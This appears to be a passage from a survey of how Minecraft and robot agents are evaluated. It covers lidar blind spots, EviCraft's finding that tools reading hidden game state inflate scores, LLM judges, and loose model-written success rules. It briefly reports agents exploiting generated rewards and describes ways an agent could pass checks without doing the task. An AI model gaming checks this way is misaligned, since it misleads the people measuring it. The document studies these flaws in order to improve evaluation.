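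So exploration guided by a vision model can work well, at least indoors, and the choice of detector can shift the success rate by 8 to 10 points. This makes the belief about Plan4MC plausible. But Wang and colleagues compared imperfect detectors with one another, not with a sensor that returns true labels, so their results don't measure how much an agent's success rate would fall without the lidar. Their human participants succeeded in 98% of episodes with the same observations as the agent, but the gap between them and the agent includes differences in exploration as well as recognition.

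The missing experiment looks feasible. PKU-RL's public *Plan4MC* code includes the trained skills and 24 tasks. Someone would need to add a detector trained on Minecraft images and a way to estimate distance, then run the same episodes with each sensor.

### How a cow can slip between the rays

The true labels apply only to what the rays hit. Suppose that a lidar spreads ten rays evenly across 90 degrees. There are nine gaps between them, so neighbouring rays are 10 degrees apart. At a distance *d*, the space between two neighbours is

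2*d* × sin(5°) ≈ 0.174*d*.

At 20 blocks, the gap between neighboring rays is about 3.5 blocks, so a target one block wide can easily fit between them. If its position is random, a ray hits it about 29% of the time. Guaranteeing a hit at that distance would require rays less than 2.9 degrees apart, which means 33 rays instead of ten. The lidar also needs rays at different heights, so the total grows roughly with the square of that number, and according to MineDojo, more rays slow down the simulation.

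The vertical gaps can be worse. Suppose an agent on flat ground looks straight ahead, with rays at 10-degree steps up and down from eye level, about 1.6 blocks above the ground. The level ray passes over a cow, which is about 1.4 blocks tall, and the next ray down hits the ground after about nine blocks. No ray would hit a cow ten blocks away, even though it would be in plain view. A level gaze is a plausible assumption because Plan4MC's training rewarded its walking policy for it.

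Hills and movement soon change these angles, and a tree is a much bigger target than a cow, so most misses would probably delay a detection instead of preventing it. Yuan and colleagues don't report how they arranged their rays, so the calculation shows how misses can happen but not how often they happened in Plan4MC.

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2023) noticed that MineDojo's lidar sometimes missed small animals, such as chickens, that were visible in the screenshot. In *LiFT*, they used the lidar to tell a language model what was in front of an agent, so that the model could propose something for the agent to learn. Their rays covered 90 degrees and reached 20 blocks.

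The paper's sample of results suggests that the lidar could miss larger animals too. In 2 of the 10 cases where the agent held a bucket or shears, the lidar listed no animals, although the setup had placed a possible target roughly five to nine blocks ahead. In one of these cases, the language model proposed watering plants. The animal may have wandered off, so the lidar did not necessarily miss it in either case.

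Other mismatches between the lidar and the image depend on the settings and the scene:

| Situation | Lidar | Agent's image |
|---|---|---|
| Cow 30 blocks away, range set to 20 | Nothing | A small cow |
| Cow 60 blocks away, range set to 999 | "Cow", if a ray hits it | A few pixels |
| Cow nearby on a dark night | "Cow", if a ray hits it | Almost black |
| Cow behind the agent, rays in all directions | "Cow", if a ray hits it | No cow |

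The lidar gives the agent less information than its own view does in the first case, but in the other three it gives information that a person looking at the screen would struggle to get or could not get at all. EviCraft, covered in the next section, measures how agents perform when they may use only what they have seen.

Even when a lidar ray hits a cow in full view, the reading shows only that a cow is there, not that the agent could have recognised it. A correct detection may also be of little use. In one experiment, Yuan and colleagues retrained the manipulation skills from wherever the finding skill had left the agent. The finding skill often led the agent to trees it had already partly cut, which made harvesting logs harder to learn. The lidar correctly detected wood nearby, but that was a poor proxy for wood the agent could easily collect. The retrained agent still did better on the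 tree-cutting tasks, with a success rate of 54.3% against 41.7% without retraining.

### When the agent must declare that it has arrived

Researchers in object-goal navigation had already dealt with much of this problem. Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, set out the recommendations of a working group on how to score the task. An episode succeeds only if it meets four conditions:

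- The agent issues a stop action, to indicate that it "believes" it has reached the object.
- It is standing somewhere that a body of its size could stand.
- It is close to the object's surface, with one metre as a suggested starting point.
- The object is in view, or would be if the agent turned or tilted its camera without moving.

They also specify that the agent should recognise the target visually, not through another kind of sensor. The evaluator still uses privileged information, because it needs the chair's position to measure the distance, but the agent never receives that information. An agent that passes a chair without recognising it gets no signal to stop, and one that mistakes a stool for a chair may stop in the wrong place and fail.

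The first section described an agent's own report as weak evidence of success. Here the report is necessary for success but not sufficient, which makes it much more useful. For example, *A General Purpose Supervisory Signal for Embodied Agents* (2022) found that agents trained with reinforcement learning alone ended 45% of episodes incorrectly in RoboTHOR, a set of simulated apartments. The paper conjectures that the agents misrecognise objects and stop too early. They had trained in a different set of homes, which may have made recognition harder. A sensor that signalled when they had found the target would have hidden many of these errors.

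Competitions differ on the last condition. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) describes a strict version in which the object must be in the camera's frame when the agent stops. AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2022* required only that the agent could see the object by turning or looking up or down, because the organisers wanted to test navigation, not camera control. An agent could therefore succeed while facing away from the object. This is reasonable if the agent saw the object on the way in, but the rule also passes an agent that stopped there by luck.

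Luck matters less when a wrong declaration is penalised. In the MultiON Challenge, where agents look for several objects in sequence, a "found" action more than 1.5 metres from the current target ends the episode, according to the challenge's *Evaluation Details*. Without a penalty, an agent could declare success at every step and pass as soon as it happened to come close enough.

Batra and colleagues also recommend a measure of efficiency, success weighted by path length. If *S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *l* is the length of the shortest path to the nearest target and *p* is the length of the agent's path, the score for an episode is

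*S* × *l* / max(*p*, *l*).

An agent that walks 80 metres to reach a chair 20 metres away scores 0.25. A measure like this would help to distinguish an agent that heads for likely places from one that covers ground until a sensor detects the target. Batra and colleagues themselves list its flaws. For instance, turning on the spot does not lower the score, and an agent that stops just outside the permitted distance scores zero, the same as one that never moves.

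The same approach would work for cows in Minecraft because the simulator keeps track of its animals, though it wouldn't work for the ocean task. The evaluator could keep the cows' true positions and hide the lidar from the agent, which would have to declare when it had found a cow. Code would then check whether a cow was within three blocks and in view.

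## EviCraft: the effect of limiting agents to what they have seen

Plan4MC's lidar appears openly among the agent's inputs. Many later Minecraft agents get similar help in a less obvious place, inside the tools they call. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, introduced one of the best known. The language model GPT-4 plays by writing short JavaScript programs, which control the character through an open-source library called Mineflayer. To get a diamond, a program can call a function named mineBlock and pass it the name of the ore. The function then works in three steps:

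1. It searches the game client's copy of the world for blocks with that name, up to 32 blocks away.
2. It picks as many matches as the program asked for.
3. It sends the character to each block to mine it and collect what drops.

A Minecraft server sends terrain to the client in chunks, which are columns 16 blocks wide that run the full height of the world. The client's copy therefore includes ore inside solid rock, and the search in step 1 does not check for line of sight. A single call can find ore 20 blocks beneath the agent's feet that the agent has never seen. The prompt for GPT-4 requires the search distance to stay at 32 and adds "Do not cheat", but this limits only the range of the search, which can still find ore through rock.

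*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much this matters. It treats such a tool as part of the agent's decision-making. The model chooses to get a diamond, but handwritten code selects which diamond and how to reach it, so the success rate measures the two together.

### Three places where facts enter

Yi and colleagues distinguish three "read sites", where facts about the world can enter an agent system:

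- Push: what the system gives the model without being asked, such as a screenshot or a list of nearby blocks.
- Query: the answers when the model asks about the world.
- Tool: what a tool reads while it runs, and anything it then reports back.

Voyager leaves all three open. Its prompt lists the names of blocks and animals within 32 blocks. Several later teams tried to make their agents perceive more as a player does. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MP5*, criticised earlier agents as "all-seeing" and had their planner query a vision-language model about the current image. Yu and Lu (2024), in *ADAM*, replaced what they call omniscient metadata with descriptions of screenshots. The simulator *MineLand* (2024) limits its agents' sight and hearing.

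Yi and colleagues read the released code of these systems, without running it, and found that all of them still let tools choose targets from hidden state.

| System | Push limited to what the agent could perceive? | Query | Tool | Range of the tool's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | No | No | No | 32 blocks |
| *MineLand* | Yes | No | No | 48 blocks |
| ADAM | Yes | No such site | No | 32 blocks |
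| MP5 | Yes | Yes | No | 5 blocks |

MP5's leak is much smaller than the others, and the evidence for it is weaker. Qin and colleagues say that the action for finding an object stops only when the object is in the image, and the action for approaching it stops when it is in the 3 × 3 × 3 cube around the agent. The released code uses a larger grid of true block types, reaching five blocks in each direction, but the release is missing part of the interface.

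Doss, Xu and colleagues (2026) also restrict the agent's tools in *MineNPC-Task*. Their suite invalidates any run that scans beyond the loaded chunks, a limit they call "a practical proxy for line of sight". This rule stops an agent from searching the whole map, but the proxy fails underground, where most blocks in a loaded chunk are out of sight.

### Evidence closure and the two-worlds test

Yi and colleagues call the missing requirement evidence closure. An agent system is evidence-closed if a fact about the world can influence its decisions only when the agent has evidence for that fact. This covers decisions made by the tools too, such as which block to mine and how to get there. A rule specifies what counts as evidence. After each event, such as a block coming into view, the runtime (the software that runs the world and the tools) updates a set of records:

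*K*ₜ = *U*(*K*ₜ₋₁, *ξ*ₜ),

where *K*ₜ is the set of records at time *t*, *ξ*ₜ is the event and *U* is the rule. The agent's evidence consists of the history of these records, its own condition (health, position and inventory) and any screenshots it has requested.

An equivalent definition compares two worlds. Suppose that worlds *x* and *x*′ differ somewhere, but the agent has received the same evidence *E* in both up to time *t*. For every possible decision *d*, a closed system must satisfy

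P(*d* | *E*, *x*) = P(*d* | *E*, *x*′).

If a buried diamond is to the north in one world and to the south in the other, and nothing the agent has seen distinguishes the two worlds, the agent must be equally likely to dig north in both. It may still find the diamond by luck. The definition restricts only the agent's decisions. The physics still uses the true world, so an agent that digs into unseen lava burns.

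Yi and colleagues tested their own software against this definition. A scripted bot stands in a closed stone room with an iron pickaxe, and a diamond ore lies outside the walls at one of two sites. When the tools may use only what the bot has seen, a search for diamond ore returns nothing and the mining tool does nothing, whichever site holds the ore. When the tools may read the loaded chunks, the same script mines the ore at either site. In a control run to check that the restricted mining tool works, the bot first walks over and sees the ore, and the tool then mines it.

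Another pair of worlds tests for outdated beliefs. The bot sees a sheep, a wall goes up to hide it, and in one world the sheep then moves six blocks. The restricted tool heads for the old position in both worlds and fails where the sheep has moved. This failure is correct, because a tool that went straight to the new position would have used a fact the bot never observed.

A finite set of scripts can't rule out every leak. The design gives a broader guarantee because the agent runs as a separate program, and the only channel between it and the world has no command for reading anything beyond the records.

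### The grounded and loaded-state conditions

The experiment compares two rules for what goes into the records. Under the perception-grounded rule, the runtime casts rays from the agent's eye in every direction and records the first surface each one hits within 64 blocks, with its true type. It also records what the agent touches or changes, and drops a record after 400 ticks (20 seconds) without a new observation. Under the loaded-state rule, the records contain every block and creature in the loaded chunks, up to four chunks away in each direction and at any depth. This reproduces what Mineflayer's tools can read.

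The grounded condition resembles a very good lidar, so gaps between its rays could in principle make search artificially hard. Yi and colleagues tested this by comparing the standard rays with a denser sensor. Within 32 blocks of the walking agent, the standard rays recorded 97.9% of the blocks that the denser sensor detected on the surface and 99.7% in caves. Small gaps between rays are therefore unlikely to explain a failure to find ore.

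All six language models used the same prompt, tools and written advice. In the main task, Survival, the agent starts with nothing and has 72,000 ticks, or one hour of game time, to progress towards opening the portal to Minecraft's final area. Code checks 22 milestones against the true state of the world. They run from holding a log (10 points) through an iron pickaxe (130), a diamond (150) and obsidian (180) to an active End portal (300). The score is the value of the highest milestone reached. Each model played ten worlds five times under each rule, for a total of 600 runs.

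| Model | Grounded score | Loaded-state score | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 154.4 | 198.0 | 43.6 (36.4 to 50.8) |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 139.6 | 176.8 | 37.2 (30.8 to 44.2) |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 137.8 | 177.8 | 40.0 (33.0 to 46.6) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 136.4 | 168.6 | 32.2 (25.4 to 40.0) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 122.0 | 157.8 | 35.8 (24.6 to 49.6) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 46.2 | 56.2 | 10.0 (−0.4 to 23.2) |

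Diamond rates are easier to interpret than points, which are a design choice. The three mid-sized models, which have "Flash" in their names, reached a diamond in 32% to 40% of grounded runs and 76% to 94% of loaded-state runs. Kimi, the strongest model, reached one in 72% of grounded runs. Comparing Kimi's grounded rate with GLM's loaded-state rate would wrongly suggest that GLM is stronger.

The weakest model gained little from knowing where the diamond ore was, probably because it rarely got as far as making the pickaxe needed to mine it.

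### Why matched worlds support a causal reading

Minecraft worlds differ greatly in difficulty. One may have a cave full of ore beside the starting point, while another starts the agent far from any opening. If the grounded agents had happened to play in harder worlds, that alone could have produced a gap. Yi and colleagues therefore started both conditions from identical saved copies of the same worlds and changed a single setting. For each world *w*, they averaged the five runs under each rule and subtracted:

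effect = (1/10) × Σ (loaded-state mean in *w* − grounded mean in *w*).

Averaging the runs within each world first is important because five runs on the same terrain aren't independent samples of Minecraft. The intervals in the table come from resampling the ten worlds, not the individual runs.

For every model except the weakest, all ten differences were positive. If the setting had no effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. All ten would then have the same sign in only 2 of the 1,024 possible patterns, so *p* = 0.002. This is strong evidence that the setting caused the gap for these agents.

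The runs diverge after they start. An agent that finds iron early soon has better tools and a different location, so by the time it looks for diamonds it is no longer in a matched situation. The total effect is still valid, because the setting caused those differences too, but it is harder to tell which step was the obstacle. Yi and colleagues therefore ran eleven stages separately with DeepSeek, supplying the items each stage required.

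In the five stages with no hidden target, such as crafting a pickaxe from supplied logs, the agent succeeded in 148 of 150 grounded attempts and 149 of 150 loaded-state attempts. In the five stages that required finding iron, diamonds, obsidian, a fortress or the End portal, it succeeded in 41 of 150 grounded attempts and 125 of 150 loaded-state attempts. The remaining stage was a fight against monsters called blazes, which the agent usually lost under both rules, succeeding in 2 of 30 grounded attempts and 7 of 30 loaded-state attempts.

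To test whether the diamond stage was feasible under grounded conditions, thirty volunteers each tried it once, using the agent's tools and the grounded records displayed as a 3D scene. They succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts, which shows that it is feasible, while DeepSeek succeeded in 11 of 30. The display may have given the volunteers some advantage over a model reading the records as text. With loaded state, DeepSeek succeeded in all 30 attempts, so the hidden information raised its success rate from well below the volunteers' to above it.

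### Removing only the line-of-sight test

The two rules differ in more than visibility. Loaded state also covers a different range and has no 20-second limit on memory. To separate these, Yi and colleagues let the grounded rays pass through solid objects and left everything else unchanged. They report the share of the gap that a change closes:

*R* = (changed score − grounded score) / (loaded-state score − grounded score).

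DeepSeek's score rose by 34.6 points out of a gap of 37.2, so *R* was 93%, and its diamond rate rose from 32% to 86%. For GLM, *R* was 96%. The other differences mattered much less. With DeepSeek, restricting the loaded-state records to blocks within 32 blocks of the agent kept 98% of the gap, and letting the grounded agent remember blocks indefinitely raised its score by only one point.

Doubling DeepSeek's time budget in the grounded setting raised its diamond rate only from 32% to 46%, still about half the loaded-state rate at the original budget. The agents also received written advice on ore depths and how to dig for diamonds, so they apparently knew roughly where to search but searched badly.

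### Hidden state in the tools alone

Another experiment approximated agents like ADAM and MP5 by keeping the model's observations and queries grounded and letting only the tools read loaded state. This tool access recovered 70% of the gap for DeepSeek (interval 48% to 92%) and 98% for GLM (81% to 121%). Diamond rates rose from 32% to 80% for DeepSeek and 88% for GLM. For these two models, limiting only what the model sees and asks did not remove most of the leak.

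The tunnelling tool, for example, should dig until it uncovers a target, but it first checks the records for one. In 737 of DeepSeek's 851 calls, it returned a target's coordinates before breaking any blocks. The model could then go straight to an ore it had never seen, even though its own observations contained no hidden information. When Yi and colleagues limited that one lookup to what the agent had seen, the share of the gap recovered fell from 70% to 48%.

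GLM's 98% is less complete than it looks, because two opposite differences roughly cancelled in the score. With hidden state only in the tools, GLM reached diamonds more often than with full loaded state (88% against 76%) but obsidian less often (26% against 38%). These percentages also don't apply directly to the published systems. MP5's tools, for example, read only five blocks in each direction, and nobody has measured how much that contributes to its results.

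### Collecting items in any order

Each step in Survival depends on the one before, so an agent missing a diamond it needs can't complete any later step. In the second task, Discovery, the agent has 144,000 ticks to collect as many different types of item as it can, in any order. If access to hidden information caused the Survival gap, that access should help in Discovery mainly with items that depend on things the agent hasn't seen.

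That is roughly what happened. Leaving out the weakest model, which collected almost no underground items, loaded state changed the number of types collected as follows:

| Kind of item | Change with loaded state |
|---|---|
| Depends on ore, deep blocks or another dimension | +27% to +93% |
| Depends on a creature or on loot | +52% to +69% |
| Drops from natural surface blocks | +7% to +15% |
| Made from surface materials | −5% to +20% |

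A general advantage, such as faster movement, would have raised the values in all four rows. The total rose by only 12–37% because most of what the grounded agents collected came from the surface.

Discovery also ranks the models differently. The three mid-sized models were within 3.2 points of one another on grounded Survival, but in grounded Discovery DeepSeek collected 118.7 types of item and GLM only 69.0. DeepSeek's lead came from crafting many more products from wood, stone and other surface materials. GLM got a diamond in 20% of its grounded Discovery runs, against 2% for DeepSeek, so a high Discovery score is weak evidence that a model is good at finding hidden things.

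### How far the result extends

The grounded condition still gives the agent more information than a camera would. The agent senses in all directions at once, even in the dark, and never mistakes one block for another. Finding a diamond under this rule therefore shows that the agent chose good places to look, but not that it could recognise a diamond in an image. When Yi and colleagues narrowed DeepSeek's sensing to a 110-degree cone, its score fell by another 12.8 points and its diamond rate dropped to 10%. The gap is probably larger for an agent that relies on a camera than it was in the main experiment. Yi and colleagues did not test the effect of recognition errors.

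The size of the gap also depends on the agent. Existing Mineflayer agents can't run in EviCraft unchanged, because their tools need a client that receives the loaded chunks. The experiment therefore doesn't show what Voyager itself would score when grounded, and an agent built for underground search might do much better. The gap persisted when DeepSeek ran in a simpler program that makes one tool call at a time (43.6 points with one set of tools and 55.2 with another). The evidence on causes is narrower, because each test used only one or two models and the tests of isolated stages used a single world.

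### When privileged tools are reasonable

Wang and colleagues say Voyager is a study of GPT-4 as an agent that keeps learning, not of 3D perception or motor control, and they don't compare it directly with agents that play from the screen. They mainly compare it with other ways of prompting a language model, adapted to the same game interface, Mineflayer, and Voyager found 3.3 times as many distinct items. Access to hidden ore locations can inflate all of those totals, but since every method used Mineflayer, access to it alone can't explain Voyager's lead.

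The EviCraft results give this position some support. Giving every model the same privileged tools raised the scores but did not change the ranking much. On Survival, only two of the six models swapped places between the two rules, and those two were one point apart with loaded state. The tools also let more agents reach the later milestones. None of the mid-sized models got beyond obsidian in more than a few grounded runs, so a researcher would learn very little from those runs about how these models plan for the Nether, which comes next.

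The same distinction applies to *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), in which four agents killed the Ender Dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. The server's log confirms the win. The agents wrote 2,783 programs and divided the work without assigned roles. Faldor and colleagues present the run as a test of long coding tasks and teamwork, and acknowledge that Mineflayer revealed blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, which the agents inspected between attempts.

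Some of the searching in that run required inference. One agent looked for the buried portal to the dragon by throwing two Eyes of Ender, items that fly towards the portal, from different places. It calculated where their paths would cross and came within 43 metres of the portal room. A human player can use the same method, though not with the exact coordinates that Mineflayer supplied. The Mineflayer library could also return the location of ore directly, so the iron and diamonds the team collected are not evidence that the agents could have found them by looking.

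## Minecraft Universe and MineExplorer: checks written by language models

EviCraft's two main tasks are enough to measure the effect of hidden information. Claims about an agent's general ability need many more tasks, because agents can be good at little beyond what they trained for. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of the Minecraft agent VPT that had extra training in obtaining diamonds. This version averaged 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 for making a crafting table from scratch, an early step towards a diamond. That was twice the score of the next best agent, but on mining and navigation tasks it had the lowest average of the four agents.

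If writing and testing one success predicate by hand took an hour, 3,000 of them would take about a year and a half of full-time work. Each task also needs a starting world that contains whatever the agent requires. Language models can produce both the predicates and the worlds quickly. For checking, a model can watch each episode and score it, as in Minecraft Universe (MCU), or write a rule in advance that code applies to every episode, as in MineExplorer. The scoring model's mistakes can vary between episodes, but a faulty rule repeats the same mistake until someone fixes it.

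### MCU's tasks and its complaints about MineDojo

MCU has 3,452 atomic tasks. Each is only a goal, such as "mine stone", with no fixed tools or surroundings. Zheng and colleagues took the tasks from the Minecraft wiki, earlier suites, brainstorming sessions and the game's data. For example, each item that players can craft yields a crafting task.

The 2025 version of MCU uses the language model GPT-4o to create a starting situation for each goal. GPT-4o writes the game commands that supply items and creatures, then reviews its own work. The simulator runs the commands and returns any errors for correction.

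An agent's score on a task can depend on the setting. GROOT scored 0.85 on sleeping in a bed when the bed was in front of it on an empty plain, but 0.50 when the agent and the bed were inside a house. In the house, it sometimes used a chest instead or walked out of the door.

Zheng and colleagues criticise MineDojo's list because only the programmatic tasks are ready to run and many creative tasks are repetitive, such as the separate entries "build a nether portal" and "make a nether portal". They also describe many creative tasks as impossible even for humans, including building a working calculator from redstone, Minecraft's version of electrical wiring. Players have built such calculators, but the task is still unsuitable for comparing current agents. The paper gives examples of these problems but doesn't count them, so we can't tell how much of the list they affect.

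MCU instructs GPT-4o to place summoned things within four blocks of the agent, and its worked example for "find a panda" puts the panda three blocks away. This weakens its search tasks because, as with MineDojo's nearby cow, success is better evidence that the agent can recognize the target than that it can search for it.

### How well MCU's judge agrees with people

Before scoring a task, GPT-4o writes criteria for it under six headings: task progress, action control, material usage, efficiency, error recognition and creativity. If the task is to build a house, the criteria for task progress are four walls, a roof and a door. GPT-4o then receives one frame for every 1.5 seconds of video, cites evidence for each heading and gives a score from 0 to 1.

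These scores include partial credit. In one of the paper's examples, an agent stacked snow blocks and a pumpkin to make a snow golem, but no golem appeared, and the judge rated its progress as "partially". An agent could therefore average 0.5 by finishing half its episodes or by getting halfway in all of them.

To test the judge, Zheng and colleagues collected 500 recordings from 60 tasks and recruited 20 experienced players for an hour each. In the first test, a player watched two recordings of the same task and chose the better one, called a tie or said both were bad. The paper's main result, 91.5% agreement between the judge and the players, is the mean of six F1 scores. The F1 score for task progress, the criterion closest to success, was 84.0.

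This comparison was easier than ordinary scoring because Zheng and colleagues kept only the 236 pairs in which the player had picked a winner, which excluded the close calls. Some pairs may also have matched a human player against an agent. Knowing which recording is better doesn't show whether either agent succeeded.

The judge's F1 score for task progress also varied by category, from 100 on survival and exploration to 62 on crafting, where the evidence can be a small icon in a menu. MineCLIP, the judge from MineDojo, averaged 34.6 and scored 0.0 on exploration. Guessing should get about half of such pairs right, so scores this low suggest that some categories contained very few pairs.

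The second test is more informative. Players gave 227 ratings to single recordings, and the judge's scores for task progress had a correlation of 0.78 with theirs. The correlation between two people rating the same recording was 0.83, so the judge agreed with a person almost as well as another person did. But correlation ignores a constant bias. If the judge added 0.1 to every score, the correlation would still be 0.78. The evidence therefore supports using MCU to rank agents more than it supports reading a score of 0.45 as a definite amount of progress. (A later section covers the accuracy of vision-language judges in general.)

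### How MineExplorer builds a task

*MINEEXPLORER* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, May 2026) builds on MCU's task list but checks success with rules instead of a judge that watches the agent. It is meant to test exploration without rewarding knowledge of Minecraft trivia. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether someone who had never played could work out each of 3,382 atomic tasks from common sense. This filter kept 1,497 tasks, such as fighting a zombie, and removed those that need game knowledge, such as brewing a healing potion.

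Five AI agents then combine these into tasks of one to four steps:

1. A task selector picks compatible tasks from ten random candidates and records which must come first. It writes an instruction that leaves some prerequisites unstated, such as making a tool before mining.
2. A scene designer writes commands to build the scene and inspects it through screenshots.
3. A milestone agent writes a rule for each step.
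4. A Minecraft expert looks for obscure game mechanics, with a wiki to consult.
5. A validator checks the order of the steps and the rules.

The agents criticise and revise one another's work before the task is final. It is hard to tell how well hidden the prerequisites usually are. As the paper describes them, its two sample tasks state their main steps openly, and one is to mine coal and then trade with a villager for an iron helmet.

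### What the rules check

The milestone agent can choose from five types of rule:

| Rule type | Recommended for | Passes when |
|---|---|---|
| `inventory_has` | Crafting, mining, eating | The agent holds at least a set number of an item |
| `position_near_with_facing` | Finding | The agent is near the target and roughly facing it |
| `position_inside_box` | Reaching a place | The agent is inside a box |
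| `count_in_box_at_least` | Placing, building | A box holds at least a set number of blocks or creatures |
| `count_in_box_at_most` | Killing | A box holds at most a set number of creatures, normally zero |

Code tests the rules after every step of the episode, which lasts up to three minutes. The rules take little compute to run and anyone can read them, but some are only loosely connected to the task.

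By default, "find" means being within 16 blocks of the target and facing within 60 degrees of its direction on either side, which covers a third of a full circle. The rule uses only horizontal distance and compass heading, so it ignores walls and whether the agent is looking up or down. The designer also has instructions to keep scenes within about 20 blocks of the start, so many targets will be close enough from the beginning. The example target in the milestone agent's prompt is about 8.5 blocks away (8 along one axis and 3 along the other).

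Suppose the task is to find a villager who is inside a windowless stone house 8.5 blocks from the start. The agent looks at its feet and turns slowly on the spot. Once its heading is within 60 degrees of the villager, the rule marks the milestone as passed, although the agent has seen neither the villager nor the house. The object-goal navigation rules described earlier would reject this episode on both distance and visibility.

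The "kill" check passes when no creature of the given type remains in a box around the scene. In a second constructed episode, the agent must kill a zombie, and the box extends 20 blocks from the start in each direction. The agent runs away and the zombie chases it. The milestone passes once the zombie leaves the box, even though the agent hasn't killed it.

Ju and colleagues anticipated this problem and warn in their prompt that a creature can walk out of a small box alive. They recommend a box of 15 to 20 blocks in each direction or one that covers the whole arena. A large box makes the error less likely, and walls around the arena could prevent it. Neither would help in a third constructed episode, in which the zombie starts in the open in daylight. Sunlight burns zombies in Minecraft, so the agent could pass the check by standing still.

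The evaluator already receives a running count of kills for each type of creature, but none of the five rule types uses it. Requiring that count to rise by one should reject both false kills.

Eating is harder to express. The prompt recommends `inventory_has` for it and describes the check as "item count changed", but the rule can only set a minimum count, and eating bread lowers the count. A milestone that requires one loaf would pass when the agent picks up the bread, before it eats any.

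### An apple lifted 25 centimetres

Generated checks can also be too strict. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ANYTASK*, have a language model invent tasks for a simulated robot arm and write a success predicate for each. The prompt includes a worked example for "Pick up an apple". The robot must be gripping the apple and must have raised it by more than half its reach, which the example takes to be 0.8 metres:

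0.5 × 0.8 m = 0.4 m.

If a robot lifts the apple 25 cm and holds it there, most people would say it has picked up the apple. The check returns failure, which is a false negative.

The 40 cm requirement is part of the example given to the model, so it isn't evidence of how often models write such thresholds themselves. As a safeguard, Gong and colleagues also require the model to reword the task to match its check. In the example, the reworded task requires a lift of half the robot's reach, so a 25 cm lift does fail it. The rewording makes the label correct by making the task harder, so readers need the new wording to interpret the success rate.

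One check that the model did write has the opposite fault. The robot must stack a softball on a clamp, and the check passes if the ball is within 5 cm of the clamp horizontally and more than 3 cm above it. The check doesn't require the robot to let go, so the robot could pass while holding the ball in the air. The generated reward also adds 100 points for gripping the ball, so the robot gets more reward for holding on than for letting go. Gong and colleagues observed a related exploit, in which agents trained on generated rewards pushed objects when they were supposed to pick them up.

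They tested whether the generated code ran, which it did 96% of the time with the best model and prompt. That shows little about whether the checks were right. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) report in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, that some systems with model-written rules test only that the code executes.

### Human validation of MineExplorer

Ju and colleagues had human annotators check their tasks by watching Claude Opus 4.6 attempt each one and inspecting the task's steps and rules. A task was valid if the order of its steps made sense, its scene scored at least 4 out of 5 for quality, and every rule matched its intended step. The annotators also reviewed tasks that a single AI agent had written, without knowing the order of the tasks in advance.

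| Steps in the task | Valid, several agents | Valid, one agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 64% |
| 2 | 84% | 56% |
| 3 | 69% | 27% |
| 4 | 66% | 27% |
| All | 78% | 44% |

Using several agents clearly helped, especially on longer tasks. Ju and colleagues removed the invalid tasks, leaving 813 of the original 1,039. The 22% removed is not an error rate for the rules, since some of those tasks may have failed because of a poor scene or a missing step.

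The percentages may also depend on the annotators. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites an earlier project in which three users approved 80%, 63% and 41% of 30 generated robot tasks. The 34-point advantage for several agents is probably more reliable than either percentage, since both sets went through the same validation process.

A bigger limitation is that the annotators saw only one model's attempt at each task. If Claude fights the zombie, the "kill" rule seems to work, and its flaw appears only when another agent runs away.

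Hand-written checks have this problem too. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the success predicates of three robot simulation suites. An expert demonstration that passes a check shows only that the check accepts one way of doing the task. In the audit, a language model compared each instruction with the code of its success predicate, predicted where the two would disagree and recreated those situations in the simulator. A second model then reviewed images of the result without seeing the code.

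The search for counterexamples found 61 defects in the checks for 49 of the 142 tasks. Forty of these defects accepted failures and 21 rejected successes. One check, for placing an object on a stand, passed while the robot still held a computer mouse 21 cm above it, much as the softball check would. After repairs, the old and new checks gave different results on up to 9.1% of a robot policy's episodes. A similar search would test MineExplorer's rules much more rigorously than watching one attempt per task.

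Ju and colleagues offer one more piece of evidence. Annotators rated how well Claude had done on a five-point scale. The average was close to 4 when all the milestones had passed and below 3 when all had failed. This is the right direction, but it only weakly supports the rules:

- The annotators could see the automatic results, which may have influenced their ratings.
- An average near 4 could include a substantial minority of false passes.
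- All the recordings came from one model.

The annotators also judged separately whether Claude had completed each milestone. Comparing those judgments with the automatic results would give the rules' sensitivity and specificity, but the paper reports neither.

### Full tasks and milestones

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best results of the 18 models tested. On four-step tasks, it achieved the final goal in 12% of episodes but passed 53% of the milestones. The tested models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to the best models at the end of 2026.

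Much of the gap between 12% and 53% arises because probabilities multiply across milestones. If an agent has to pass *k* milestones and passes each independently with probability *m*, it completes the task with probability *m*ᵏ. The last column below applies this formula to Claude's milestone rates.

| Steps | Milestones passed | Final goal achieved | Predicted by *m*ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7% | 77.7% | 77.7% |
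| 2 | 56.7% | 32.7% | 32.1% |
| 3 | 55.4% | 20.7% | 17.0% |
| 4 | 53.4% | 12.3% | 8.1% |

Real milestones aren't independent, but the formula comes fairly close. Claude's milestone rate drops by 21 points when a task gains a second step and barely changes as more steps are added. A steady milestone rate would produce a similar fall in full-task success, so the continued fall is weak evidence that Claude loses track of longer tasks.

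Loose rules probably inflate the milestone rate more than the full-task rate, because an agent that passes "find" by turning on the spot gets credit for one milestone but still has to pass the others to finish the task. The later section on reporting covers how to weigh full against partial credit.

The looseness of "find" also complicates one of the paper's main conclusions, that models perceive the world better than they reason about it. On four-step tasks, Claude scored 56.9% for perception and 51.0% for reasoning. Passing a milestone earns credit for every ability that Ju and colleagues consider necessary for it, so the two scores don't come from separate tests. "Find" milestones presumably count towards perception more often than towards reasoning, and they are among the easiest to pass by accident. This could produce such a gap even if the model were equally good at both.

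## BASALT and SIMA: human judges and on-screen text

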